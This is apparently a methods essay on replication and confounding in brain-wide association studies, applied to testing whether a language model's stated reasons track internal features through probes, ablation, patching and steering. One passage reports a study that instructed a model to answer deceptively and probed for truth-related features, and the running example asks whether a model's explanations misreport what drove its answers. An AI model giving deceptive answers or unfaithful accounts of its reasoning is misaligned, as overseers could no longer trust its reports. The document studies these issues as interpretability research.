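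The usual remedy is cross-validation. The researcher divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits the weights on four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Spisak and colleagues found that cross-validated estimates were not inflated on average at any sample size. They then applied ridge regression to data from about 1,000 young adults in the Human Connectome Project. For five of six traits, including age and cognitive ability, samples of 75 to 500 people gave high power and replicability. The prediction method used by Marek and colleagues did so for three of the six.

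In *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, the original team (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of traits. They ran their critics' code on 64 pairs of traits and brain measures in the children's data, which came from 21 sites. The share of associations that replicated was 31 per cent with 1,000 children for fitting, 14 per cent with 500, and zero with 75. The strongest association, between connectivity and cognitive ability, replicated with 200 children for fitting and 200 for testing, but its accuracy was about 40 per cent lower than in the young adults.

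The two sides used similar statistical tests but drew their conclusions from different sets of results. Spisak and colleagues counted a result as replicated if it was significant in cross-validation and again in a second sample from the same dataset. They looked for the sample size at which a given trait's result replicated 80 per cent of the time. Marek and colleagues required predictions in the second half of the children to exceed nearly all those from shuffled data, and also examined how far the correlation fell. In their reply, Marek's team used Spisak's criterion but counted how many of a broad set of traits met it. They also argued that drawing repeated samples from one dataset, as both sides had done, makes results look more reproducible than they would be in a new and more diverse population.

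Spisak and colleagues are right that an in-sample correlation should never be used as the estimate, and a few hundred people can be enough for a strong association. But cross-validation also has limits. Weights fitted to few people predict less well, so even the average of 1,000 small studies underestimates what a large one could achieve. Researchers can also overfit to the cross-validation by trying many analyses. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite a competition to identify autism from brain scans in which cross-validated accuracy kept improving as entrants spent more time with the data. The models that scored best in cross-validation did worse on data the organisers had held back.

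Later studies also found that a few hundred people can be enough for some associations. Wang and colleagues needed about 500 people for replicable results in the UK Biobank. The correlation in unseen data averaged 0.24 with 487 people who had a history of psychoactive substance use, while reaching that level with healthy participants took 1,116. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) reports that 21 of 58 traits replicated when 425 people or fewer were used for fitting. Half of the stable traits did so, compared with 19 per cent of passing states. For a language model, collecting enough prompts is easier than making sure that the test prompts differ in the ways that matter from those used for fitting.

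### Same symptoms, different brain weights

*Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* (Xu, Dall'Aglio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of test data can matter. The researchers studied 6,935 children in two cohorts. Of these, 4,892 came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, the American project that also supplied Marek and colleagues' data, and 2,043 came from the Generation R Study in Rotterdam. The researchers reduced 60,726 connectivity measures to 100 components, then used a form of canonical correlation with a penalty on the weights to relate those components to eight scales of psychiatric symptoms.

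For each analysis, the researchers fitted the weights on data from 18 American sites and tested them on data from the other three, repeating this with 30 different splits of the sites. They then applied the same weights to the Dutch children's data.

| Symptom pattern | r at the fitted sites | r at the other American sites | Splits significant at the other American sites | r in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
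| Attention problems | 0.23 | 0.12 | 24 of 30 | 0.03 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.22 | 0.07 | 12 of 30 | 0.03 |
| Anxious and withdrawn behaviour | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5 of 30 | 0.02 |

Xu and colleagues accepted the patterns for attention and aggression as valid within the American cohort and rejected the third. In Rotterdam, only the attention pattern was significant, and in only one of the 30 splits. Sample size is unlikely to fully explain the weak replication, because the Dutch sample was larger than the American test sets. The researchers suggest that differences in how parents report symptoms and unmeasured differences between the populations may have contributed, but they didn't test these explanations and had only one outside cohort.

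The result would have looked much stronger under a more common kind of replication, which fits new weights to the second dataset. When the researchers did this with the Dutch data, all three symptom patterns reappeared. They scored the children's symptoms with both the American and the Dutch weights, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 to 0.97 for attention problems and at 0.83 or more for the other patterns. Although the mixtures of symptoms were nearly the same in both countries, the brain weights that went with them were not.

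Some of that agreement may have come from the questionnaire alone. Symptoms that occur together in American children probably also do so in Dutch children, regardless of how the symptoms relate to the brain. A researcher who refits the analysis in a second language model could be misled in the same way, since the same mixture of reasons might reappear only because both models learned to write similar explanations.

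Xu and colleagues also found that the correlations in the American data fell less from the fitting data to the test data when every site contributed children to both. In a study of stated reasons, the wording of a cue corresponds to the site. If the same sentence about an expert appears in both the fitting and the test data, weights that only detect that sentence can score well on the test.

### Large weights on features without the signal

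Even when a combination of features predicts new reports well, a feature with a large weight can carry no signal itself. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. One channel measures x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. A second channel measures only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s, so the two channels get weights of equal size, although x₂ contains no signal.

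In a network, x₁ could be a feature that responds to both expert opinions and formal language, and x₂ a feature that responds only to formal language. If the explanations follow the expert's opinion, the regression will subtract x₂, which cancels the part of x₁ that responds to formal language. A researcher who reads the weights directly would then wrongly conclude that formal language makes the model give the expert less credit.

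An uninformative channel can even get more weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, one channel correlated at 0.83 with the condition the researchers wanted to detect and the other at 0.04. The best combination reached 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. An informative feature can also get very little weight, because ridge regression divides the weight among near-copies of a feature.

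Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern, which indicates how strongly each feature reflects the combined signal. For a single predicted report R̂, the entry for feature j is:

aⱼ = Cov(Hⱼ, R̂) / Var(R̂)

In the example with x₁ and x₂, R̂ equals s, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The weights in canonical correlation have the same problem, and *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, a paper on brain–computer interfaces, converts them in a similar way.

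For ordinary regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the actual report, so it amounts to analysing the features one at a time. The combination measures how well the features together predict the report, and the separate covariances show which features vary with it. Neither shows which features the network uses. For example, if experts' sentences in the prompts are usually formal, x₂ will also have a nonzero entry in the pattern.

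The distinction between weights and pattern also affects later interventions. Steering along the weights would raise x₁ and lower x₂ by equal amounts, which an expert's sentence doesn't normally do. Steering along the pattern would raise x₁ alone, which is closer to the effect of adding an expert's opinion.

### A replication ladder for networks

For language models, the lesson of the two cohorts is to test the same weights on material increasingly different from the material used to fit them.

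| Rung | What changes | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | The questions, with the same cue wordings and topics | The weights fitted accidents of the original sample |
| New wordings | The sentence that conveys the expert's opinion | The features respond to particular phrases |
| New topics | The subject of the questions | The relation depends on the subject, for instance because the features detect medical questions and the model credits experts more in medicine |
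| New training seed | The network, trained again by the same recipe | The relation is peculiar to one training run |
| New model family | The design, training data and developer | The relation depends on how the original family was built or trained |

How widely a result must replicate depends on the conclusion. An auditor checking one deployed model needs to test the result on new cases, wordings and topics, but a failure to replicate in another company's model would not undermine the audit. Even a result that replicated in every test would not identify the variable, because the weights may have generalised through a proxy such as the difficulty of the question.

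The researcher can apply the same weights unchanged only within one network, because features don't correspond from one network to another. For a new seed or model family, the researcher can keep the examples used to build each probe, the layer's relative depth and the fitting method the same. This produces new weights, so it is closer to the refitting in Rotterdam than to the stricter test. Alternatively, the researcher can fit a linear map between the two networks' activations on unrelated text, without using any reports, and use it to transfer the original weights. If the prediction then fails, the map may be at fault, so the researcher should first check that it transfers a simple known property, such as the language of the text.

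A replication at any level may fail because the new set is too small, or because the reports in it hardly vary, which would weaken any correlation. Once these explanations are ruled out, refitting the weights helps to locate the problem. If the original weights fail on new topics, but weights fitted to some of those topics predict reports on the rest, then the reports are related to the activations there too, but through different features. If the refitted weights also fail, the features probably have no useful linear relation to the reports on those topics.

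These tests are valid only if the researcher carries out the work in a fixed order:

1. **Split.** Before computing any correlation, set aside whole groups of material. With 60 wordings of the expert's sentence and questions on 30 topics, the researcher might lock away 20 wordings, 10 topics and a fifth of the questions on the remaining topics. All responses to one question stay on the same side of the split.
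2. **Develop.** Use the remaining material to choose the layer, the number of components and λ by cross-validation, leaving out whole wordings and topics each time. Every step that learns from the data, including the scaling and the components, has to be repeated on the training part alone.
3. **Freeze.** Fit the final weights on all the development material. Record them together with the rules for scoring explanations and the lowest correlation that will count as a success on each rung.
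4. **Test once.** Apply the frozen weights to the locked questions with familiar wordings, then to those questions with the locked wordings, then to the locked topics with familiar wordings. Report every result, with intervals computed by resampling whole wordings or topics.

If the researcher changes the weights after seeing a result, the locked material that produced it becomes development material, and the next test needs new locked material. Prompts are easy to replace, but networks from other seeds and families are scarcer, so it is best to leave those networks untouched until the frozen weights have succeeded on new topics.

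## Choosing what to control for

Replication can't show that weights depend on a proxy if every test contains that proxy. In June 2026, brain researchers described a large example of this in the American children's data, and it changed how they interpreted one of their own best-known results.

### One pattern behind hundreds of traits

In *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, Marek, Donohue and colleagues (2026) widened the search from 41 traits to 649 variables, including income, sleep, screen time, personality and medical history. They correlated each variable with the strength of each of 55,278 connections between brain regions, about 36 million correlations in total, in 2,316 children. They then repeated the analysis in 2,263 other children from the same study.

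The strongest association, at r = 0.24, was with the socioeconomic status of the child's neighbourhood, as rated by part of the Child Opportunity Index. The correlation for the total score on the cognitive tests (labelled IQ in the paper) was 0.16. Of the 40 variables with the strongest associations, 37 were socioeconomic, and the other three concerned sleep and screen time. In the second group of children, 37 of the top 40 were again socioeconomic. A weighted combination of connectivity measures predicted neighbourhood status in that group at r = 0.40, explaining 16 per cent of the variance.

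The correlations for each variable form a map of the connections that vary with it, and correlating two maps shows how similar they are. The IQ map correlated at 0.72 with the status map. One pattern accounted for 34 per cent of the variance across all 649 maps, and it was almost identical to the status map (r = 0.97). The pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed the socioeconomic variables and recomputed it, which suggests that the similarity didn't arise simply because so many of the variables were socioeconomic.

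The more closely a variable was related to status, the more strongly it was associated with connectivity (r = 0.87 across the variables). This may be why cognitive ability has usually shown stronger links with the brain than mental health has. IQ correlates with neighbourhood status at 0.31, and the behaviour problems score at only −0.09.

The shared pattern's location was also odd, given how closely the pattern resembled the IQ map. It was strongest in regions that handle movement and sensation, and weakest in the frontoparietal network, which is most active during complex reasoning. It resembled maps of sleep (0.44) and of the effects of stimulant medication (0.49), and correlated slightly negatively with maps of brain activity during reasoning tasks.

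### Adjusting for a third variable

The usual way to control for a covariate Z is a partial correlation. The researcher uses linear regression to remove from H and from R everything that Z predicts, then correlates what is left. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

r(H,R | Z) = (r(H,R) − r(H,Z) × r(R,Z)) / √((1 − r(H,Z)²) × (1 − r(R,Z)²))

Suppose an internal variable and a stated reason have a correlation of 0.30, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the difficulty of the question. Controlling for difficulty reduces the correlation between them to (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.07. The internal variable accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in the stated reason before the adjustment, and less than half a per cent of the remaining variance after it. Detecting a correlation of 0.07 at P < 0.05 with 80 per cent power takes about 1,600 independent cases,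 compared with 85 for a correlation of 0.30.

The adjustment removes only what the researcher has measured. If the measure of difficulty has a reliability of 0.6, its correlations with H and R shrink from 0.5 to about 0.39, and the partial correlation is 0.18 instead of 0.07. The extra 0.11 is confounding that remains because difficulty was measured poorly, and it would look like a real link between H and R.

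In the children's data, adjusting for neighbourhood status weakened 95 per cent of the associations between connectivity and IQ, and about 70 per cent were no longer significant. The strongest associations weakened the most. The correlation for the combined prediction of IQ fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Marek says in a news report by Mesa (2026), *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, that accounting for status eliminated the link his group had found earlier. But the paper's figures show that some of the link remained, because a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance, down from 13 per cent.

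The choice of status measure also mattered. In their 2022 study, Marek and colleagues had adjusted for parental income, race, marital status and several other characteristics, but not for neighbourhood opportunity, and the strongest 1 per cent of correlations fell by just 0.014. A study of stated reasons could make the same mistake by adjusting for a question's length when its difficulty is what matters.

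### Training only on better-off children

If a model that predicts IQ has really learned to detect socioeconomic status, it should fail when trained on data in which status hardly varies. Marek's team tested this using canonical correlation, fitting weights on 579 children at a time and applying them to 579 others who covered the full range of status.

| Children used for fitting | Out-of-sample correlation with IQ |
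|---|---|
| Full range of neighbourhood status | 0.30 |
| Higher status only | 0.01 |
| Lower status only | 0.30 |

The three training samples were equal in size and had matching distributions of IQ, so neither a smaller sample nor a narrower range of scores explains the failure. The team then gradually widened the range of status in the training data. Status and IQ had a correlation of only 0.08 among the best-off children, and the models began to generalise only when that correlation rose above about 0.10. As a control, the team restricted the training data by behaviour problems, which made no difference. Models that predicted status were much less fragile, and still reached more than 0.20 when fitted only to children with high IQs.

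The success of the lower-status sample is harder to interpret. Status scores in these data have a long tail at the bottom, so the lower group probably still contained a wide range of neighbourhoods. A model could have learned status from that range. Alternatively, connectivity and test scores may really be more closely related among poorer children. The paper describes the dependence on status as nonlinear, which fits both explanations.

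The researchers then used their models fitted to predict IQ, unchanged, to predict status, and the models predicted status better than IQ. In machine learning this is called shortcut learning, in which a model picks up an easier variable that correlates with its target. Models fitted to predict status did not show this effect, since they too predicted status better than IQ.

The link between brain connectivity and IQ was statistically sound, and it replicated in thousands of children because the children in every sample also differed in where they lived.

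### What adjusting does in different causal diagrams

A covariate that weakens a correlation isn't necessarily a confounder. The effect of adjusting depends on where the covariate stands in the causal diagram.

| Role of Z | Diagram | What adjusting for Z does |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | H ← Z → R | Removes a link that exists only because Z affects both |
| Earlier cause | Z → H → R | Keeps the effect of H on R, but discards the differences in H that Z produced |
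| Mediator | H → Z → R | Removes a real effect of H |
| Collider | H → Z ← R | Creates a link where there may be none |

In the brain data, H is connectivity, R is IQ and Z is neighbourhood status. Marek's team treat status as a confounder, partly because of how adjusting for it changes the IQ map. If status had added the motor and sensory pattern to that map, adjusting should remove the pattern and leave something closer to known maps of cognition. After adjustment, the IQ map's similarity to the stimulant map did fall sharply, from 0.42 to −0.08. The rise in its similarity to the map of reasoning tasks, from −0.04 to 0.16, is much less convincing, since 0.16 is a weak resemblance and only just significant (P = 0.045).

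Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-wide functional connectivity patterns support general cognitive ability*, had proposed a different causal order, in which status affects connectivity, which in turn affects cognitive ability. For example, poor sleep in a noisy neighbourhood might alter connectivity in motor and sensory regions, and this might lower test scores. The association between connectivity and IQ would then be real, and adjusting for status would discard much of the evidence for it.

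The published correlations allow a rough check of whether connectivity accounts for the whole effect of status on IQ. If it does, and relations are linear, status and IQ can correlate at no more than 0.40 × 0.36, or 0.14. They correlate at 0.31, which suggests that status also affects IQ by routes that don't involve connectivity, and so is at least partly a confounder. Noise makes this less certain, because correcting for it by dividing by 0.48, the reliability of connectivity in these children, raises the limit to 0.30. The combined scores are probably more reliable than 0.48, so the limit is probably lower and a separate route still seems likely. But mediation could account for more of the relation than the raw figures imply.

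Whichever of these two diagrams is right, adjusting for status is a reasonable way to estimate what connectivity contributes to IQ. But the adjustment doesn't show that the neighbourhood caused the brain differences. *Education and Income Show Heterogeneous Relationships to Lifespan Brain and Cognitive Differences* points out that researchers often enter status as a "nuisance variable", although it may be a marker of other traits, including genetic ones. Mesa reports that the team acknowledge they can't directly prove cause. In the same article, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who wasn't involved, suggests that some of what they detected may be closer to a passing state than to a lasting effect on development.

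Adjustment is more dangerous when the covariate could result from the variables under study. *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology* examines the common practice of adjusting for IQ when relating brain structure to symptoms of the disorder. After adjustment, symptoms were associated with considerably less of the brain in both the American and the Rotterdam children. That would happen if IQ were a confounder, but IQ might also be a step between brain structure and symptoms, or a common effect of both. The paper recommends against routinely adjusting for IQ.

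### Likely confounders in a network

In the expert example, at least five other variables could link the probe score, H, to the weight the explanation gives the expert, R, even if the explanation did not use H.

| Suspected confounder | How it could link H and R | A way to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | In medicine, the model may follow experts more and also write about them more | Compare cases within each topic |
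| Difficulty | On hard questions, the model may lean on the expert and have little else to cite | Measure how often the model errs on the question in separate runs without the cue |
| Length | A long prompt shifts the activations and offers more reasons to share the weight among | Count the tokens, or write prompts of equal length |
| The cue's words | The sentence raises H, and the model can reread it while explaining | Compare only prompts that contain the same sentence |
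| Stock reasons | The model may credit experts on certain kinds of question, whatever produced the answer | Have another model explain answer (B) to the same prompt, and use the weight it states as Z |

A stock reason that appears in every explanation can't produce a correlation, because it doesn't vary. It becomes a problem when the model gives it only for some questions, and those questions also differ from the rest in H. The second model helps because it has no access to the first model's activations, so any weight it gives the expert must come from the text and from general ideas about how people use expert advice. It should explain (B) every time, even where the first model chose something else. Otherwise its explanation would depend on the first model's answer, and adjusting for the explanation would partly adjust for that answer.

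Timing is a useful guide in choosing covariates. The topic and length of the prompt are fixed before the model computes anything, so H can't affect them. The length of the explanation and the confidence the model expresses come afterwards and may result from H. Difficulty is safe to control for if the researcher measures it in separate runs, but not if it is measured by whether the model got this particular answer right.

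A researcher studying a network can also assign some of these variables, whereas a researcher studying children can't assign their neighbourhoods. Adding the expert's sentence to a random half of the questions makes its presence independent of topic and difficulty, which gives an unconfounded estimate of its effect on the answers and explanations. The correlation between H and R can still be confounded, because H varies among prompts that all contain the sentence, and that variation may come from difficulty or something else that wasn't randomised.

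### The answer as a covariate

The answer, Y, is the most tempting variable to control for, because under reconstruction (H → Y → R), comparing cases with the same answer should remove the link between H and R. With the correlations from the earlier linear example, the numerator of the partial correlation between H and R given Y is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7, which is zero. Adjusting for the answer would then correctly show that the report adds no information about H beyond what the answer already gives.

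The trouble is that H is seldom the only thing that affects the answer. Suppose the model's own knowledge of the subject, K, sometimes favours (B) too. Suppose also that the explanation depends entirely on K, and appeals to the subject matter whenever K favours (B). The diagram is:

H → Y ← K → R

H cannot affect R through any path. In a set of 400 prompts, H and K are unrelated, and the model answers (B) if either one favours it.

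| Expert's influence (H) | Own knowledge favours (B) (K) | Answer (Y) | Explanation appeals to the subject (R) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | (B) | Yes | 100 |
| Strong | No | (B) | No | 100 |
| Weak | Yes | (B) | Yes | 100 |
| Weak | No | Another option | No | 100 |

Across all 400 cases, half the explanations appeal to the subject whether H is strong or weak, so the correlation between H and R is zero. Among the 300 cases where the model answered (B), half the explanations still appeal to the subject when H is strong, but all of them do when H is weak. If the model chose (B) when the expert had little influence, its own knowledge must have been the reason. H and R each correlate with Y at 0.58, so the formula gives a partial correlation of −0.5 between H and R, controlling for Y.

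This false link is easy to mistake for tracking because the model seems to appeal to the subject less often when the expert had more influence, as it would if its reports were accurate. Even if the researcher doesn't enter Y in a regression, analysing only the cases in which the model chose (B) will produce the link, and keeping only the cases in which the cue changed the answer may do so too. That second restriction is a natural choice because those cases have a known cause.

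Adjusting for Y closes the route through reconstruction but opens one through K. Adjusting for K as well would work in this example, but K stands for everything besides H that affects both the answer and the explanation, and no researcher can be sure of having measured all of it.

The researcher can avoid the choice by writing the same answer, (B), into all 400 conversations. This blocks reconstruction without creating the false link, because they keep every case instead of selecting those in which H or K happened to be strong.

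### Checking for a proxy, in order

The researcher draws the causal diagram before anyone looks at the correlations. For each covariate, the researcher writes down which arrows could run between it and H, Y and R, then drops any covariate that H or R could affect. Someone who has already seen the results can too easily find a reason to keep whichever adjustment gave the better answer.

The next step is to adjust for the remaining covariates and report the correlation with and without them. Linear regression may leave some of a covariate's influence in place. If the model follows the expert only on the hardest tenth of questions, for example, adjusting for difficulty as a single number won't remove all of its influence, and sorting questions into several levels of difficulty works better. For prediction weights, removing a confounder from both the training and the test data can inflate or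 deflate the result, so Marek's team removed the effect of status from the test data only.

Restricting the training range is a stronger check because it doesn't assume that the confounder has a linear effect. The researcher fits the weights on questions of nearly equal difficulty and tests them on the full range. As in the brain study, the restricted and unrestricted training sets should have the same number of cases and a similar spread of reports, and a set restricted by an irrelevant variable serves as a control. The researcher can also resolve the ambiguity that remained in the brain study's results for lower-status children, by writing enough questions to fit separate weights at each of five narrow levels of difficulty. If these weights fail at every level, the weights fitted on the full range were probably measuring difficulty. If they work at only some levels, the relation between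 H and R probably depends on difficulty.

The last check is whether the weights predict the suspected confounder better than they predict their target. For example, if predictions from weights fitted to the reports correlate at 0.35 with new reports and at 0.50 with difficulty, the weights could be using difficulty as a shortcut, or the reports could be noisier. If the reports have a reliability of 0.5 and difficulty is measured almost perfectly, correcting for noise raises the first correlation to 0.35/√0.5, or 0.49, which almost removes the difference.

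This comparison is also misleading for a variable that is supposed to affect H. A good probe for the expert's influence should predict whether the expert's sentence is in the prompt, and will very likely predict this better than the explanation's content. Likewise, in the brain data, if status affects connectivity and connectivity affects IQ, a model that uses the right connections could still predict status better than IQ.

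A fairer version uses test cases in which the confounder and the target are unrelated. Marek's team approximated this by drawing many test groups of 50 children and examining those in which status and IQ had no linear relation. Models of IQ still reached 0.24 in these groups, and models of status reached 0.30. The groups had to be small because status and IQ are closely related in the full sample. With a large pool of prompts, a researcher can select thousands of test cases across which difficulty is uncorrelated with the reports, then measure how much predictive accuracy remains.

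## Testing whether the associated variable drives the answer

A correlation between an internal variable and the answer can persist after every adjustment even if the network never uses the variable. In a small example from Guo and colleagues' work on feature discovery scores, a network stores the same number in two places and computes its answer from only one. The unused copy predicts the answer perfectly across prompts because it always equals the used one, but changing it doesn't affect the answer. Testing more prompts can't reveal which copy the network uses, since the two differ only when someone alters one of them.

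Real networks also hold information that doesn't affect their answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching those tokens didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A correlation is still a good reason to test a variable, because most variables that drive an answer also vary with it.

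### Running an ablation, a patch and a steering test

Each test compares two runs of the same prompt, one unaltered and one with H changed. Suppose H is an autoencoder feature with direction d and strength f, and the prompt contains the expert's sentence recommending (B).

To ablate the feature, the researcher runs the prompt once and records the feature's strength at every token and the probability of (B). They then run it again, subtract f × d from the activations wherever the feature is active, let the later layers compute from the edited activations, and record the probability again. The edit keeps the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so it removes only the feature.

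Patching also needs a donor run, for instance the same question with a neutral sentence of equal length in place of the expert's. The researcher replaces the feature's strength at each token with its strength in the donor run. If the feature carries the expert's influence, the probability of (B) should fall towards its value in the donor run. To check the code, the researcher can copy a run's activity into itself, which should change nothing. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), this check left the probability of the expected answer at 0.998, the same as with no patch.

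Steering does not require a donor. The researcher adds αd at the chosen tokens, keeping α within the feature's normal range of strengths, then repeats the run with −α.

In all three tests, the average effect on the answer is the mean difference between runs with and without the change:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [pᵢ(B) with H changed − pᵢ(B) with H unchanged]

Here is an ablation on four prompts, with invented probabilities.

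| Prompt | p(B), unaltered | p(B), candidate feature ablated | p(B), random feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The candidate's average effect is (−0.30 − 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.05)/4 = −0.20, so removing it lowers the probability of (B) by 20 percentage points on average. The random feature's average effect is −0.0025. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) counts a variable as causal only if editing it changes the answer score by more than a matched null does. The random feature is the null here, though a real study would use many random features.

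### Do the strongest associations have the largest effects?

Guo and colleagues tested whether features associated with a model's answer also drive it. They studied four open models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B), each with an autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to find features associated with the probability of the answer, and another 1,755 to measure the effect of altering those features. Their main association score, FDFI, allows for correlations among features.

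They compared it with a score based on gradients. A gradient measures how steeply the model's output changes with each activation, and multiplying it by a planned edit predicts the edit's effect if the edit is small. One backward pass per prompt gives this prediction for every feature. The researchers then steered with each selected feature and checked which score had put the feature with the largest effect per unit of steering in first place. They could do this for 28 combinations of model and task.

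| Score used for the ranking | Correct out of 28, steering by one standard deviation | By the feature's highest observed strength | By five times that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI association score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Size of the probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient prediction | 28 | 16 | 5 |

Picking at random would be right in about 3.3 of the 28, so the association score was no better than chance. But all these features had already passed a significance test, so the result is only about ranking features within a shortlist. Association could still be useful for drawing one up. The gradient also had an advantage in getting its perfect score, because the researchers computed it on the same prompts they steered.

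Guo and colleagues then made a fairer comparison. They used each method to choose a set of up to ten features for each combination, then ablated the whole set on prompts they had not used to choose the gradient or correlation sets. The gradient sets had a larger effect than the correlation sets in all 28 combinations, by an average of 0.95 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient method, because it selected features whose predicted effects add up. The correlation method ignored sign, so its sets could mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it, and their effects would partly cancel.

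One of their examples shows that a feature's rank can be a misleading guide to its effect on the answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of 39 features raised this to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the top-ranked feature was four times larger. The researchers selected this example afterwards, using a rule that required the gradient set to do better, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

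Some of the mismatch arises because an association score may be measured at the wrong token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30 to 37 per cent of the selected features had a noticeable predicted effect when ablated, although a probe reading only the last token predicted little or none. Almost none of these features were ever active at that token. Averaging each feature over all positions mostly fixed this, but the probes still overstated the effects.

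Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the weights of a probe for truth. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, and the full rankings had a correlation of 0.10. They then ablated 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped.

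| The 16 features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score, allowing for how active each feature is | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Gradients did badly here, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, because the two studies used them differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by slope alone, whereas Guo and colleagues multiplied the slope by the edit. The size of an ablation depends on how active the feature is, so removing a feature that is nearly always at zero changes almost nothing, however steep the slope. Allowing for activity also greatly improved the choice of features from the probe. The best set flipped nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1 per cent. A score derived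 from a probe can therefore find features with large effects, but the probe's weights alone are a poor guide.

A large effect doesn't show what a feature does. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the features that were high in both rankings, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The ablation pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest.

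The best evidence in favour of correlation comes from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). It correlated each feature's activity during the answer with whether the answer was correct, then steered with the most positively correlated feature in each layer. This raised Gemma-2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. With random features, or features chosen using shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 6 per cent. But guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the random features had probably stopped the model from answering in the required form, which makes them a weak comparison.

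Better formatting may also account for some of the gain. In one run, the unsteered model scored 55.4 per cent when forced to choose one of the four letters, compared with 56.3 per cent with steering. But steering only with features related to subject matter kept most of the improvement.

Cho and colleagues also tested which correlated features were worth keeping. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 passed when the task was to refuse harmful requests, 24 of 31 on MMLU, and only 5 of 31 on a harder version of MMLU. Researchers therefore can't assume that a fixed share of correlated features will matter.

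### How interventions mislead

When a researcher ablates a feature, later components can compensate and hide the feature's importance. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of compensation varies from input to input, so an average may miss it. To check for compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding later components at their values from the unaltered run. If the ablation's effect grows, those components were compensating. If it shrinks, the test is inconclusive, because holding them fixed also blocks any effect that normally passes through them.

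Redundancy produces the same misleading result without any compensation. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the model choose (B). Ablating either one alone leaves the probability of (B) at 0.90, but ablating both lowers it to 0.30. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, its activity did not recover before the movement was due.

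The remedy is to ablate features together as well as one at a time. A list of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs, so grouping features that are active on the same prompts and ablating each group is more practical than testing every pair. Larger groups can also mislead. Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent as they ablated up to 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent when they ablated all 126, because the last features added pushed the answer the other way. Reporting the effect at several group sizes would reveal such a reversal.

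An intervention can also push activity outside its normal range, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually works. When Cho and colleagues steered Gemma-2 2B towards refusing harmful requests, refusals rose from 46 to 60 per cent at the normal strength, but fell to 7.5 per cent at twice that strength. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which strong steering made a model repeat the word "school".

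To avoid this, the researcher can keep the feature within its observed range, try several strengths in both directions, and count how often the model still gives a valid answer. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an effect only if the model kept answering "True" or "False", which it did in every run in the table above. They also compared the sizes of the edits. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe removed 13.9 per cent of the activations' magnitude but flipped half as many answers as ablating the features high in both rankings, which removed 5.7 per cent. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the difference in flipped answers.

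*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that even a patch within the normal range may change the answer by activating a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. If the expert's influence passes through the feature, the expert's sentence should also have less effect when the feature is held at its value from the neutral prompt.

A feature can be set to zero, to its average or to its value in another prompt, and each replacement tests a different change. Zero is a normal value for an autoencoder feature but may be unusual for a neuron. For testing the expert's influence, the most relevant replacement is the feature's value in the matched neutral prompt, which contains the same question without the expert's opinion. The researcher should choose the main replacement in advance and check whether another leads to the same conclusion.

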